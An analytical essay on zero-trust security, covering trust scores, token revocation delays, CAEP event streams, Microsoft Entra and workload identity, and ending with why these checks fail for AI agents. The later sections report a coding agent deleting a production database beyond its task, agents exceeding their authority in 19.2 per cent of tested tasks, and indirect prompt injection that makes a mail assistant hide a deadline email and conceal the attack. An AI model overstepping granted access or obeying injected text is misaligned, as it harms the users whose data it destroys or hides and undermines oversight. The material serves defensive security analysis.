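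Most published systems are simpler. Of the 50 studies that Nam and colleagues compare, half use a weighted sum like the one in the constructed example, probably because weighted sums are quick to compute and easy to explain. Researchers have proposed more machine-learning models since 2025. In 68 per cent of the studies, researchers tested their systems in simulations they had built themselves, so the evidence for any of the methods is limited. Nam and colleagues also graded the studies from 0 to 2 on how well they follow the zero-trust tenets. The average was 1.1 for repeatedly re-evaluating trust and 0.6 for improving the model from new data. A single reviewer assigned all the grades, so small differences between them mean little.

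A weighted sum usually has no meaning outside the system that produced it. An organisation can compare the HR account's score of 0.755 with the threshold, but it cannot check whether 0.755 is the right score. *Zero Trust for Cyber Resilience* (2023) defines the trust score as the probability that a subject is not hostile to the system. An organisation could test such a score against outcomes, because about nine in ten of the requests that score 0.90 should turn out to be harmless. Statisticians call a score that passes this test calibrated.

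Calibration would also make it possible to derive the threshold from costs. Let p be the probability that a request is legitimate, H the harm from admitting an attacker and R the cost of refusing a legitimate user. Granting access has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p)·H < p·R, which is the same as p > H / (H + R)

The threshold should be 0.99 if admitting an attacker does 99 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, and 0.90 if it does nine times as much. Calibration requires a record of which past requests were hostile, which is hard to obtain because attacks are rare compared with ordinary requests and some remain undiscovered. Bradatsch and colleagues filled their test system with dummy values and left measuring wrong decisions to future work.

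Attackers can also try to raise their own scores. *TrustZero* (2025) is designed to make this slow. Servers sign a user's public key, a number that identifies the user, and the score is the number of valid signatures. Someone who invents a fake identity must spend time dealing with many different servers before the identity becomes useful. This should discourage an attacker who needs hundreds of fake identities quickly. The design offers less protection against the theft of an old account, because the thief also gets all the signatures its owner has collected.

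A patient intruder can evade behaviour scores. An intruder in the HR account could open 30 records a day, the top of the employee's normal range, and have 600 after 20 working days without one unusual day. If the system keeps updating the normal range, the intruder could also raise the daily number slowly. Nam and colleagues find a related weakness in the research, where many systems condense activity into summary figures before scoring it and so lose the order of events and the boundaries between sessions. They warn that this may hide attacks carried out over a long period.

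### Tuning and wrongful denials

Rose and colleagues expect a new system to refuse some requests it should approve, because administrators will misconfigure rules and the inventory will omit devices or programs that people need for work. Equipment that departments bought without telling the IT staff is especially likely to stop working. The guide therefore includes a tuning phase, in which administrators adjust the criteria or the weights and thresholds. The length of this phase depends on how many wrong decisions the organisation will tolerate.

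Administrators can tune the system by running it in reporting-only mode, in which it grants most requests and logs them. It still blocks the clearest cases, such as requests that fail multi-factor authentication or come from addresses that attackers are known to control. Administrators then compare the log with the rules they plan to enforce. Google had done something similar when it simulated its new rules on real traffic.

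Reporting-only mode also shows administrators what normal activity looks like, which a contextual algorithm needs as a baseline. However, if an attacker is already on the network, as zero trust assumes, the baseline may include the attacker's activity, and the system may later treat it as normal. An organisation can reduce this risk by examining the accounts with access to its most sensitive data before relying on their history.

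Wrongful denials can outnumber correct ones even when the system is quite accurate. In another constructed example, 2,000 employees make 50 requests each per day, and the system wrongly refuses one in a thousand, or 100 a day. If an intruder makes ten requests and the system refuses nine, only nine of the day's 109 denials, about 8 per cent, are correct. Staff who investigate the denials will mostly find legitimate requests, and may stop looking carefully.

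Rose and colleagues caution against repeatedly prompting people for extra identity checks when their behaviour fits their usual pattern. They describe "security fatigue", in which users face so many security demands that their work suffers. In 2020 they knew of no rigorous study of how people behave in an organisation that uses zero trust, mainly because there were few large examples to study.

### Threats to the decision process

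The policy engine and the policy administrator control every connection, which makes them valuable targets for attackers. Rose and colleagues warn that staff with access to the engine's rules could change them without approval or damage them by mistake, and that a compromised policy administrator could open connections the engine would have refused. They recommend logging and auditing every configuration change. They also warn that software agents given administrative work may be easier to deceive or impersonate than human administrators.

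An outage can be just as disruptive. An attacker may flood the policy components with traffic or block the route to them, and a cloud provider may take them offline by accident. If the whole organisation depends on one engine, everyone may have to stop work. Running copies in several places reduces the risk, but an attacker can still cut off a single branch office or a remote employee.

An organisation should decide in advance what its enforcement points do when they cannot reach the engine. Refusing all requests follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny by default, but it lets anyone who can cause an outage stop work. Continuing with the last known rules keeps people working, but may admit someone whose access the engine would have revoked.

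Stolen credentials remain useful under zero trust. An attacker with an HR employee's credentials and company laptop may still be able to open the employee database. The architecture should stop the attacker from moving on to systems outside that employee's job, and a contextual algorithm may detect unusual activity within it. Rose and colleagues therefore expect attackers to target the accounts that already have access to what they want.

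Stored traffic records and access rules show which accounts can reach which resources, which could help attackers choose their targets. Rose and colleagues therefore want these stores to have the strictest access restrictions of all. Monitoring also has gaps, because much of the traffic on a network may be encrypted, and the organisation may see only where it came from and where it went. Proprietary data formats can also tie an organisation to a supplier whose product has failed or proved insecure.

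The guide leaves open how attackers will adapt. They may put more effort into tricking people into giving up their second authentication factor, or concentrate on the parts of an organisation that still rely on a perimeter. Rose and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody had yet developed measures to compare the success of zero trust with that of older approaches.

### Each request or each session

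The guide is unclear about how often the policy engine should decide on access. Rose and colleagues define zero trust using "per-request access decisions", but under their third tenet, access is granted for a session. They add that trust may have been evaluated only "sometime recently", and not directly before the session or transaction begins.

These statements agree if "request" means a request to open a session. The engine would then decide once for each session with each resource. The guide's abstract supports this reading, since it places authentication and authorization before the session. But Rose and colleagues warn against treating later requests as valid merely because the subject has logged in, and their sixth tenet calls for continual re-evaluation.

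The HR example also requires more than one decision per session. If the employee connects to the database at nine o'clock and uses the same session all day, an engine that decides only at connection cannot react to the hundredth record. For the alert to work, some component must detect each request for a record and report it to the engine while the session is open.

NIST's later guidance, which draws on systems it built in a laboratory with commercial products, describes both kinds of decision. In NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2022), the system evaluates an access request, creates a secure session if it meets the policy, and then assesses the session continuously. In NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, the enforcement point monitors the subject's actions during the session and reports them to the decision point. The decision point also receives new information about the subject,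 the device and current threats, and can let the session continue, limit it or end it.

An enforcement point in the middle of an encrypted connection cannot read the requests that pass through it. NIST suggests placing it next to the subject or the resource, where it can read the requests, or having another system supply information about them. The HR database, for example, could report which records the employee opens.

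The other obstacle is that evaluating every request in real time may take too many resources. NIST acknowledges this, so although the enforcement point would ideally wait for a decision each time, in most cases it would instead apply a stored set of rules, perhaps with instructions on when to require further checks. The system still checks each request, but against rules that someone wrote or the decision point issued earlier. A limit of 100 records a day works well under this arrangement because the enforcement point can count the records itself. But a newly discovered infection on the employee's laptop doesn't affect access until the decision point receives a report of it and sends a new instruction.

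Bradatsch and colleagues found that calculating a score took 0.01 to 0.04 milliseconds, with little difference between the simple and the complicated method. With 64 enforcement processes sending requests at once, the whole decision took about 295 milliseconds when the system had to fetch the attributes from a database, and 126 milliseconds when they were already cached.

At the faster speed, an HR employee who opened 100 records in a day would wait about 13 seconds in total for decisions, which is hardly noticeable. A payroll program that read 20,000 records one after another would wait 42 minutes. The faster speed also depends on stored attributes, which may have changed since the system last fetched them.

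## Keeping a decision current during a session, 2020–2025

An access token normally works until it expires, even if its holder loses their job ten minutes after receiving it. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, in the version for its developer service Azure DevOps, explains that Microsoft's identity service, Entra, checks the account and the company's access rules at login, then issues a token that usually lasts an hour. If an administrator deletes the account during that hour, Azure DevOps may not react until the token expires.

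The delay occurs because a service can accept such a token without contacting the issuer. The issuer writes the user's identity, the intended service and an expiry time into the token, then signs it with a secret cryptographic key. The service can check the signature and read the contents itself, which makes the check fast. But the signature only proves that the issuer once made these statements, and they may no longer be true.

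The user's software often holds a second credential, a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. The issuer can check the account again during this exchange. Disabling an account therefore stops new access tokens immediately, but those already issued keep working.

The problem is worse when one organisation identifies the user and another runs the application, an arrangement the Jericho Forum had wanted. The application usually starts its own session after checking the token, and that session can outlast the token. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* reports that such sessions often last days or weeks, and that the application had no way to receive security updates after the initial login.

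### Shorter lifetimes, or asking the issuer

The simplest remedy is to make tokens expire sooner. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for federal agencies and their cloud providers, generally recommends that tokens last no more than an hour, and less for riskier resources. NIST kept the one-hour limit in the final version, published in September 2026, according to *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026). The guidance is voluntary unless a policy or contract makes it binding.

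If a user's circumstances change at a random moment, the token will on average stay valid for another half of its lifetime. Cutting the lifetime from an hour to five minutes reduces this average delay from 30 minutes to two and a half, but it requires twelve times as many refreshes, and each one can fail if the issuer is slow or offline. With five-minute tokens, an outage at the issuer would lock out almost everyone within five minutes.

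The Entra version of Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* says the company tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its services less pleasant to use and less reliable "without eliminating risks". Software can usually refresh a token in the background without interrupting the user. But an organisation that also wants fresh proof of identity has to prompt the user, and frequent prompts cause the security fatigue that Rose and colleagues warned about.

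Another remedy is introspection, in which the service asks the issuer whether a token is still active each time someone presents it. A revocation therefore takes effect at the next request. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe a similar arrangement for logins, in which a central server keeps the state of every session and applications query it. They note that people usually consider this more secure because the organisation can revoke a session centrally.

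The central server must then answer a query for every request, which adds delay and makes it a single point of failure. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that this design has traditionally worked poorly in large decentralised systems and usually doesn't work across organisations. A service can store each answer for a few minutes to reduce the load, but a revoked token then keeps working during that time.

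Introspection also returns only information the issuer has, so an organisation still needs a way to report a problem from the system that discovers it to the systems that should act on it.

One login can produce access tokens for many services, and Galluzzo and Regenscheid warn that cutting off all of them may be extremely complicated or even technically impossible. Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* reports that in the final guidance, NIST and CISA describe ways to share revocations between identity providers and services but acknowledge that system-wide revocation is not always possible for tokens that services validate on their own.

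Attackers can also use a token to create a credential that remains valid after the token is revoked or expires. The security newsletter *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* (Wes, 2026) describes a CISA exercise in which testers acting as attackers used a stolen refresh token to create a new credential for an application. That credential still worked after the organisation's response, which had focused on the original user. Wes recommends measuring the time from the revocation command to the last successful request, because a success message in the console shows only that someone sent the command.

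### A laptop fails its health check

The third remedy reverses the direction of the messages, so that whoever learns of a change tells the services that need to know. The Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines how organisations set up a stream of such messages from a sender, called the transmitter, to a recipient, called the receiver. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), usually called CAEP, defines the messages that concern sessions.

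Suppose an employee called Jana has the HR database open on her company laptop when a scan at 14:00 finds that its disk is no longer encrypted. With CAEP, her session could end as follows:

1. The company's device management service marks the laptop as non-compliant. It creates a `device-compliance-change` event that identifies the laptop and the company, and gives the old status (`compliant`), the new status (`not-compliant`) and the time of the change.
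2. The service signs the event and delivers it to the identity provider, which had subscribed to its stream.
3. The identity provider verifies the signature and passes the new status to its policy engine. The HR database requires a compliant device, so the engine decides to revoke access.
4. The identity provider sends the HR application a `session-revoked` event that names Jana, her laptop and the company. Her session on a healthy phone can continue, because the event applies only to sessions that match all three.
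5. The HR application ends the session and refuses the next request. It can show Jana a reason included in the event, such as that her device is no longer compliant.

CAEP standardises the messages in this sequence, but the decision in step 3 depends on the company's own rules. Another company might let Jana keep reading records but stop her from changing them.

The profile's six other event types include `credential-change`, which reports a new, altered or revoked credential, such as a reset password. The issuer can send `token-claims-change` if a statement in a token stops being true, for instance because Jana changes roles. An `assurance-level-change` event reports that the user has since logged in by a stronger or weaker method. Transmitters use `session-established` for a new session and `session-presented` when they see an existing one in use.

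The last type, `risk-level-change`, gives a risk level of low, medium or high for a user, device or other subject. A security company might send it after finding unapproved software on Jana's laptop. The profile recommends including a reason but doesn't require one, so the receiver may get only the sender's conclusion. An organisation that acts on these levels therefore relies on another company's scoring, which, like trust scores, has unexplained weights and thresholds.

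Events take time to arrive. In CAEP's sample messages, the transmitter issues the message 168 seconds after the change. These values are only illustrative, but they show why the profile records both times. Polling can also add delay. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft on making products work together, allows either the transmitter to push events or the receiver to poll for them. A receiver that polls every ten minutes can be ten minutes late, much like a service that waits for a ten-minute token to expire.

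A quiet stream could mean that nothing has happened or that the connection has failed. OpenID Foundation's *SharedSignals* (2025), the text of the framework, lets a receiver request a test event to find out which. A transmitter must also announce when it is about to pause or disable a stream, though it could not do so if it crashed suddenly. If the events stop, an organisation has to choose between refusing access and relying on old information, just as it does when an enforcement point cannot reach the policy engine.

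A product can support CAEP and still be unable to handle Jana's laptop. Tulshibagwale and colleagues describe three uses: ending sessions, reporting changed credentials and reporting changes in device compliance. A product can conform to their draft by supporting just one. If the identity provider accepts only credential changes, the process stops at step 2, even though both suppliers can truthfully advertise support for the standard.

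Sharing events also exposes staff to more monitoring. A record of when and where Jana's sessions appear can reveal a stolen account, but it can also show her employer when she starts work and how long she is away from her desk. The OpenID Foundation warns that events may contain personal information and that a stream could give others unauthorised access to private data. It requires the transmitter to get the user's consent before including data they have not already agreed to release. This may not protect employees much, since refusing could make it hard to do their jobs.

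### Microsoft's version

Microsoft began offering a system of this kind before the standard was final. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), Entra's continuous access evaluation entered public preview in October 2020 and became generally available in January 2022. It is based on CAEP, and Microsoft first applied it to Exchange (email), SharePoint (files) and Teams (meetings and chat).

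These services subscribe to events from Entra. If an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Entra sends an event to Exchange. When the user's email program next presents its access token, Exchange checks both the token and any such events. It refuses the request and returns a "claim challenge", which is a signal to discard the stored token and go back to Entra. Entra then evaluates the user again and requires a new login. The system works fully only with software updated to handle the challenge.

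Because the services no longer depend on expiry to catch these changes, Microsoft issues tokens that last much longer. An ordinary Entra access token lasts an hour by default, but one issued under continuous access evaluation can last up to 28 hours. A company's setting for token lifetimes does not apply to these sessions. Applications refresh their tokens less often, so a network problem or an Entra outage is less likely to interrupt work. Microsoft says the change makes applications more stable without weakening security.

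The time a change takes to reach a service depends on the kind of change:

| Change | Documented delay |
|---|---|
| The user moves outside the permitted network addresses | Immediate |
| An administrator disables the account or revokes its sessions, or someone changes the password | Usually near real time, but up to 15 minutes |
| An administrator changes an access policy or a group's membership | Up to one day, or two hours for some policy updates |
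| Any change, where the software does not support the system | Up to one hour by default, when the token expires |

A fifteen-minute delay is probably tolerable for a person reading email, though an AI agent could make many tool calls in that time. The one-day delay is more surprising, because an administrator who removes someone from a group may expect that person to lose access at once. For urgent changes, Microsoft's documentation recommends also revoking the user's sessions.

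The system wouldn't necessarily end Jana's session either, because a failed device check is not one of the events Entra sends. It sends events when someone deletes or disables an account, changes or resets a password, turns on multi-factor authentication or revokes a user's refresh tokens, and when its own risk detection rates a user as high-risk. Microsoft said in an early announcement that it would later add changes in device state, but a copy of its resilience guidance from August 2026 still lists the original five events.

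If the failed health check triggers none of these events, Jana's token might keep working for most of the 28 hours unless an administrator notices the failure and revokes her sessions manually. An ordinary token would work for at most an hour. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer token lifetimes are not necessarily good. The longer lifetime is a good tradeoff when an account is disabled, because the service usually receives notice within minutes, but a poor one when nobody reports the change.

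The system also does not support guest accounts, which companies often give to outside partners. When several people are editing a document together, someone who should have lost access may keep it until they close the document or the application. Location checks fail on some networks where a laptop's traffic reaches Entra and the application by different routes. To avoid locking out legitimate users, Entra then normally issues a one-hour token that suspends the application's location check.

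Reversing a mistaken revocation can also take longer than the revocation itself did. If an administrator disables the wrong account and immediately restores it, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the user again, and Exchange takes 35 to 40 minutes.

None of these remedies reliably stops forged tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen signing key to make their own tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one federal agency. The issuer had no record of those tokens, so it had nothing specific to revoke. In many such cases, they write, organisations could detect the intrusion only by analysing account activity and logs. They therefore require identity providers to monitor how tokens are used, for example by checking for logins from two places too far apart to travel between in the time. This is a serious argument for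 monitoring staff, but such monitoring doesn't require an employer to keep the records indefinitely or let managers see them.

### Calls between programs

When Jana clicks an employee's name, the HR application might call a payroll service, which calls a database. Her laptop sends only the first request. If the other programs trust any request from the same network, a careful access decision about Jana does not prevent lateral movement between them.

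NIST's SP 800-207A (Ramaswamy Chandramouli and Zack Butcher, 2023) extends zero trust to these calls. It covers applications made of many small services, often spread across several clouds. Operators start and stop copies of a service all day and move them between machines, so the recipient of a call can learn little from a network address about which program is calling. The guide recommends giving each running program, or workload, its own identity.

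SPIFFE, an open standard, provides such identities. A payroll service might have the name `spiffe://example.org/payroll`, where `example.org` is the organisation's trust domain and `payroll` is the service. Software on the machine checks details of the running program, such as the container it started from, against a register of approved workloads. If they match, the program receives a short-lived certificate containing its name. It therefore doesn't need a password in its configuration files, where an attacker might find it.

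A small program called a sidecar proxy runs beside each service and handles its network traffic. When the HR application calls payroll, the two services' proxies check each other's certificates and encrypt the traffic between them. Payroll's proxy then checks whether the HR application may perform this operation and, separately, whether Jana may. SP 800-207A calls for all of these checks because the HR application may be allowed to read salaries when some of its users are not.

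Like the enforcement points in NIST's laboratory systems, the proxy usually applies rules it received earlier, which can be out of date. Each call also passes through two extra programs, which gives engineers more to maintain and adds a little delay. At two milliseconds per call, a page that needs twenty calls in sequence takes 40 milliseconds longer.

Short lifetimes cause less trouble for programs than for people. Programs can renew their certificates automatically, so an organisation can replace certificates every hour or more often without interrupting anyone. However, if the issuing service stays offline until the certificates expire, the programs stop accepting one another's calls. A certificate also identifies a program without proving that it is behaving properly. An intruder who controls the payroll service can use its identity for every call that payroll is allowed to make.

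### What NIST tested

NIST published the final version of SP 1800-35, its practical guide to implementing zero trust, in June 2025. NIST and 24 collaborators, mostly technology suppliers, had built 19 example systems from commercial products. The account of continuous session checks discussed with the 2020 architecture comes from earlier drafts of the guide.

The builds were functional demonstrations in which engineers set up a situation, such as an employee requesting a resource from a compliant or non-compliant laptop, and recorded whether the system responded as expected. Some scenarios tested changes during a session, such as a user failing to reauthenticate. Rose and colleagues had found in 2020 that no single product supplied a complete zero-trust network. The 19 builds are useful because they show that engineers can combine existing products into systems that make and enforce the intended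 decisions.

NIST's guide is good evidence that zero trust is feasible, but weak evidence of how well it protects an ordinary organisation. NIST did not set out to measure how much such a system reduces intrusions. A laboratory has no employees trying to do their jobs, and no intruder who spends months looking for the one application left outside the system. It also can't show how often a company's own inventory would cause wrong refusals. The suppliers helped to build the examples around their own products, with expertise that a typical customer may not have.

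### Federal deadlines and audits

The US government required zero trust without waiting for such evidence. In May 2021, President Biden's Executive Order 14028 required federal agencies to plan for it. In January 2022, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-22-09, which gave agencies until the end of September 2024 to meet specific goals. Staff had to use multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, or tricking someone into revealing a password or code. Agencies also had to encrypt internal web traffic and consider both the user's identity and at least one fact about the device when granting access.

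An agency can satisfy that last rule by checking one fact about a device at login, even if it never checks the device again that day. The memorandum pushed agencies beyond passwords and perimeters, but complying with this rule doesn't show that their access decisions stay current.

In November 2022, the Defense Department gave itself until the end of the 2027 fiscal year to reach a "target level" of zero trust. This leaves its networks with a mix of old and new controls for several years.

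Audits mostly compare an agency's work with its plan. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined the Secret Service's move to zero trust. It found progress in adopting cloud services and recording events on the network, but the Secret Service had not finished moving to IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses. Congress can learn from such an audit whether an agency is late, but not whether a stolen token would now be less useful. An agency could complete every item in its plan and still leave tokens active long after dismissing the people who hold them.

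### Surveys and breaches

Gartner, a research firm, surveyed 303 security leaders in late 2023 and reported that 63 per cent of organisations had fully or partly implemented a zero-trust strategy. For most of them, the strategy covered half of their systems or less. "Partly" could mean anything from a few protected applications to nearly all of them. The survey recorded what security leaders said about their own organisations, so it gives no direct evidence of protection.

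IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach* report for 2022 comes closer to measuring an outcome. For the report, the Ponemon Institute studied 550 organisations that had suffered a breach. Breaches cost organisations with zero trust about $1 million less on average than those without it. This may be because smaller zones of trust limit an intruder's movement, but organisations that adopt zero trust may also have larger security teams, better backups or more practice in responding to attacks. The costs are estimates based on interviews, and IBM sells security products.

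Every organisation in that sample had already had a breach, so the comparison cannot show whether zero trust makes breaches less likely. Attacks that zero trust prevented would not appear in the data, and the average cost of a breach could be lower because organisations contained breaches sooner, even if zero trust prevented none.

A better study could follow similar departments that adopt the same controls at different times, and compare intrusions and their damage before and after each change. But zero trust requires more logging, so a department might discover intrusions it would previously have missed, and its recorded number could rise even while the real number fell. Regular tests with planted credentials would avoid some of this problem, because the testers would know how many attempts they had made and how long each stolen token continued to work.

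## Why decisions at login or at intervals fail for AI agents, 2025–2026

When someone takes over an account, they can use it until the organisation revokes its access. A faster user can do more in that time:

exposed actions = action rate × delay before revocation

Suppose an employee makes one request every ten seconds and an AI agent makes five tool calls a second. An agent may be much slower if it waits for its language model before every call, or much faster if it writes and runs a script.

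| Delay before revocation | Employee | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 168 seconds, as in CAEP's sample messages | about 17 | 840 |
| 15 minutes | 90 | 4,500 |
| One hour | 360 | 18,000 |

The organisation would have to cut the delay from 15 minutes to 18 seconds to limit the agent to the employee's 90 actions. With an ordinary token, the delay is at most one hour, and the average of half an hour still gives the agent time to make 9,000 calls.

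### When one call is enough

The number of calls an agent makes is a poor guide to the damage it does. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* records that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses.

Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent used an access token that PocketOS had created for adding and removing web domains, but Crane says he did not know that the token also permitted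 deletion of volumes.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its instructions. Models generate such explanations in response to questions, so this one is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's service treated it like a request from any other script. The service deleted the volume at once, although the same deletion could be undone for 48 hours if made through Railway's dashboard. Railway later recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to the service.

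No component decided whether a task in staging justified deleting a production database. Faster revocation could not have prevented the deletion, because the agent needed only one call. More frequent token checks would not have helped either, because Railway checked the token on that call and it was valid.

TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a similar allegation about another coding agent, Claude Code. One command can delete thousands of files, so the figures do not show how fast the agent made tool calls. But if the account is accurate, the deletions took less than an eighth of the 15 minutes that a revocation can take.

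### A new purpose under the same identity

Norm Hardy described a related weakness in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record statistics, and the billing records were in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records. A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

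Prompt injection can turn an AI agent into a confused deputy. An attacker places text in material that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows it as an instruction. If an agent authenticates at 9:00 and reads a malicious email at 10:30, it may work for the attacker from then on, using the same token on the same machine. The check at 9:00 could not have accounted for an email that had not arrived, and a second check of the agent's identity and device at 11:00 would also pass.

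Hardy's operating system could have prevented the damage by checking whether the user, and not just the compiler, had the right to write to the file. That check helps less with an agent that manages someone's mail, because the agent already acts on the user's authority and the user has every right to delete their own messages. The system would need to determine whether the instruction came from the user or from the sender of an email. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, point out that language models do not inherently distinguish trusted instructions from hostile text in the data they read.

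Li and colleagues study agents on shared supercomputers and describe a problem they call the "hijacked authorized agent". A user there may work on three projects, each with its own data. An agent started for one project inherits the user's access to all three, so an attacker who hijacks it does not need to steal a password or gain new privileges. The system authenticates the agent because its credentials are valid, and authorizes it because the user has those permissions.

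*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) explains that a defence that stops outside text from influencing an agent's actions would also stop much legitimate work, because an agent often learns what to do next only from what it reads. For example, it may have to find a supplier's invoice number in an email before it can look up the payment. According to the paper, the security consequence arises when the system executes the resulting call, and a check at that point can still stop the call.

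### How often hijacking works

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as a message or a file, and tried to make the agent perform a particular harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened.

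In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A successful attack makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's ordinary work, so a rule that lets a mail assistant mark messages as read would have allowed this action.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3 per cent of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

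A low attack success rate gives limited protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker who succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time would have about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Real attempts are not independent, because a message that has failed will probably fail again and a skilled attacker learns from each failure.

The competition made attacks easier in some ways than they would be in practice, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, and say that the rates do not show how often attacks occur in the real world. However, the rates also include many drafts. Participants submitted only about 68,000 of their attempts for judgement, and 13 per cent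 of those succeeded. In most scenarios, a working attack did not count if the agent openly reported it to the user. The competition tested models from 2025, and the PocketOS agent ran on a later one.

### Permitted steps that add up to a leak

A check on every call can still miss a leak if it judges each call alone. Suppose a payroll employee's agent makes these three calls:

| Call | What the rules say about it | Decision |
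|---|---|---|
| Read the salary file | Payroll staff may read salaries | Allow |
| Summarise the file | The agent may process files it has read | Allow |
| Email the summary to a supplier | Payroll staff may write to suppliers | Allow |

The company forbids sending salary data outside, but the agent has just sent some. To stop the third call, the system would need a record that the email's text came from the salary file. A contextual algorithm might not help, since reading one file and sending one email is ordinary behaviour.

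*ChainCaps* (2026) uses a similar example, in which salary data meant for internal use ends up in an outgoing message even though the system authorized each call. The agent may rewrite the data or mix it with something else along the way, so a filter that searches outgoing mail for salary figures would probably miss a sentence such as "drivers earn about a tenth more than warehouse staff".

Sometimes the text itself contains no sign of a problem because the decision depends on other facts, such as how a recipient is related to the organisation or what happened earlier in the session. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examines such cases. The test cases involve a cooperative agent and no attacker, but the designers deliberately withhold the decisive facts from the model. An agent that doesn't know a recipient works for a supplier cannot apply a rule about suppliers to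 that recipient.

The steps of an attack may also be divided between agents. Li and colleagues describe one hijacked agent that leaves sensitive data in a shared location and another, working for a different user, that picks it up and sends it out. Each agent's activity looks harmless when viewed alone.

A crude remedy is to block all outside email for the rest of a session once the agent has read salary data. This would stop the leak, but it would also block an innocent message to the same supplier about a late delivery. A more precise rule requires tracking the data through every step, including those inside the language model, where it is hard to tell which inputs influenced a sentence.

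An employee could carry out the same three steps by hand. Companies have mostly relied on payroll staff to know they shouldn't, and have accepted that access rules would not catch everyone who did.

### No ordinary day for comparison

A contextual algorithm can flag the HR employee's 100 records because her working days are similar. An agent's work can vary much more. It might open 12 records on Monday, none on Tuesday, 2,000 on Wednesday for the annual pay review, 35 on Thursday and 600 on Friday. A daily limit that never interrupts this work must be at least 2,000 records. On a day when the agent needs only 12, an attacker could use the agent to copy another 1,900 without exceeding the limit.

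The time and place of a request are also less informative for agents. An agent may routinely run overnight in a distant data centre. If it shares an employee's account, the system may receive requests from her desk and the data centre at the same time, which would suggest a stolen token if a person had made both.

Li and colleagues expect behaviour monitoring to miss a hijacked agent that keeps to tasks broadly fitting its role. The argument is plausible for general assistants but much weaker for agents with one narrow job. An agent that only checks invoices may behave more regularly than any employee, so a sudden request for salary files would stand out.

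An organisation can also compare an agent's behaviour with its current task instead of its past behaviour. Li and colleagues built a system that gives each agent a profile of permitted files, tools, network addresses and data volumes, based on what the agent is supposed to do. In one of their tests, these limits alone detected 75 per cent of attacks, and adding known attack patterns raised this to 100 per cent. Li and colleagues designed the attacks themselves and used only four types, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would detect an attacker who knows the profile and stays within it. Someone also has to know enough about the task in advance to write a useful profile.

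### Whose action was it?

When an agent uses a person's own credentials, the log records the agent's actions as that person's. The organisation can't set a lower limit for the agent than for the user, or revoke the agent's access without locking the user out. The agent's activity also enters the user's behaviour history. If the agent opens 2,000 records in an afternoon, the system may come to treat that as normal for the user, and a thief who later steals the user's password could then open as many without appearing unusual.

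The user may be unable to explain what happened. In Dziemian and colleagues' email scenario, the log would show that the user's account marked the deadline message as read, but the user saw only a harmless summary. Many products keep a history of tool calls, which Dziemian and colleagues consider too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively.

Booth and colleagues ask how organisations could keep a tamper-proof record of an agent's intent as well as its actions. They also want to track where the agent's instructions and data came from. Giving the agent its own identity would be a good start. The log could then show that Jana's agent opened the file, and an administrator could revoke the agent's access while Jana kept working.

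But this doesn't establish why the agent opened the file. Jana may have asked for it, or the agent may have followed an instruction hidden in a web page. The agent's statement of intent would not prove which, because a hijacked agent could give a false one.

### Agents that overstep without an attacker

Several recent tests measure whether agents stay within the authority they were given when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) presents 286 tasks based on real incidents, each with a statement of what the agent may do. The researchers tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three versions of the software that runs the model and its tools. Across the 6,864 runs, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of tasks.

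Ordinary pressures led agents to exceed their authority more often than malicious instructions did. More reasoning made no consistent difference, but asking the user before finishing could help an agent stay within its authority. Agents overstepped at similar rates whether or not the action caused direct harm, so a test that counts only harmful outcomes would miss many violations.

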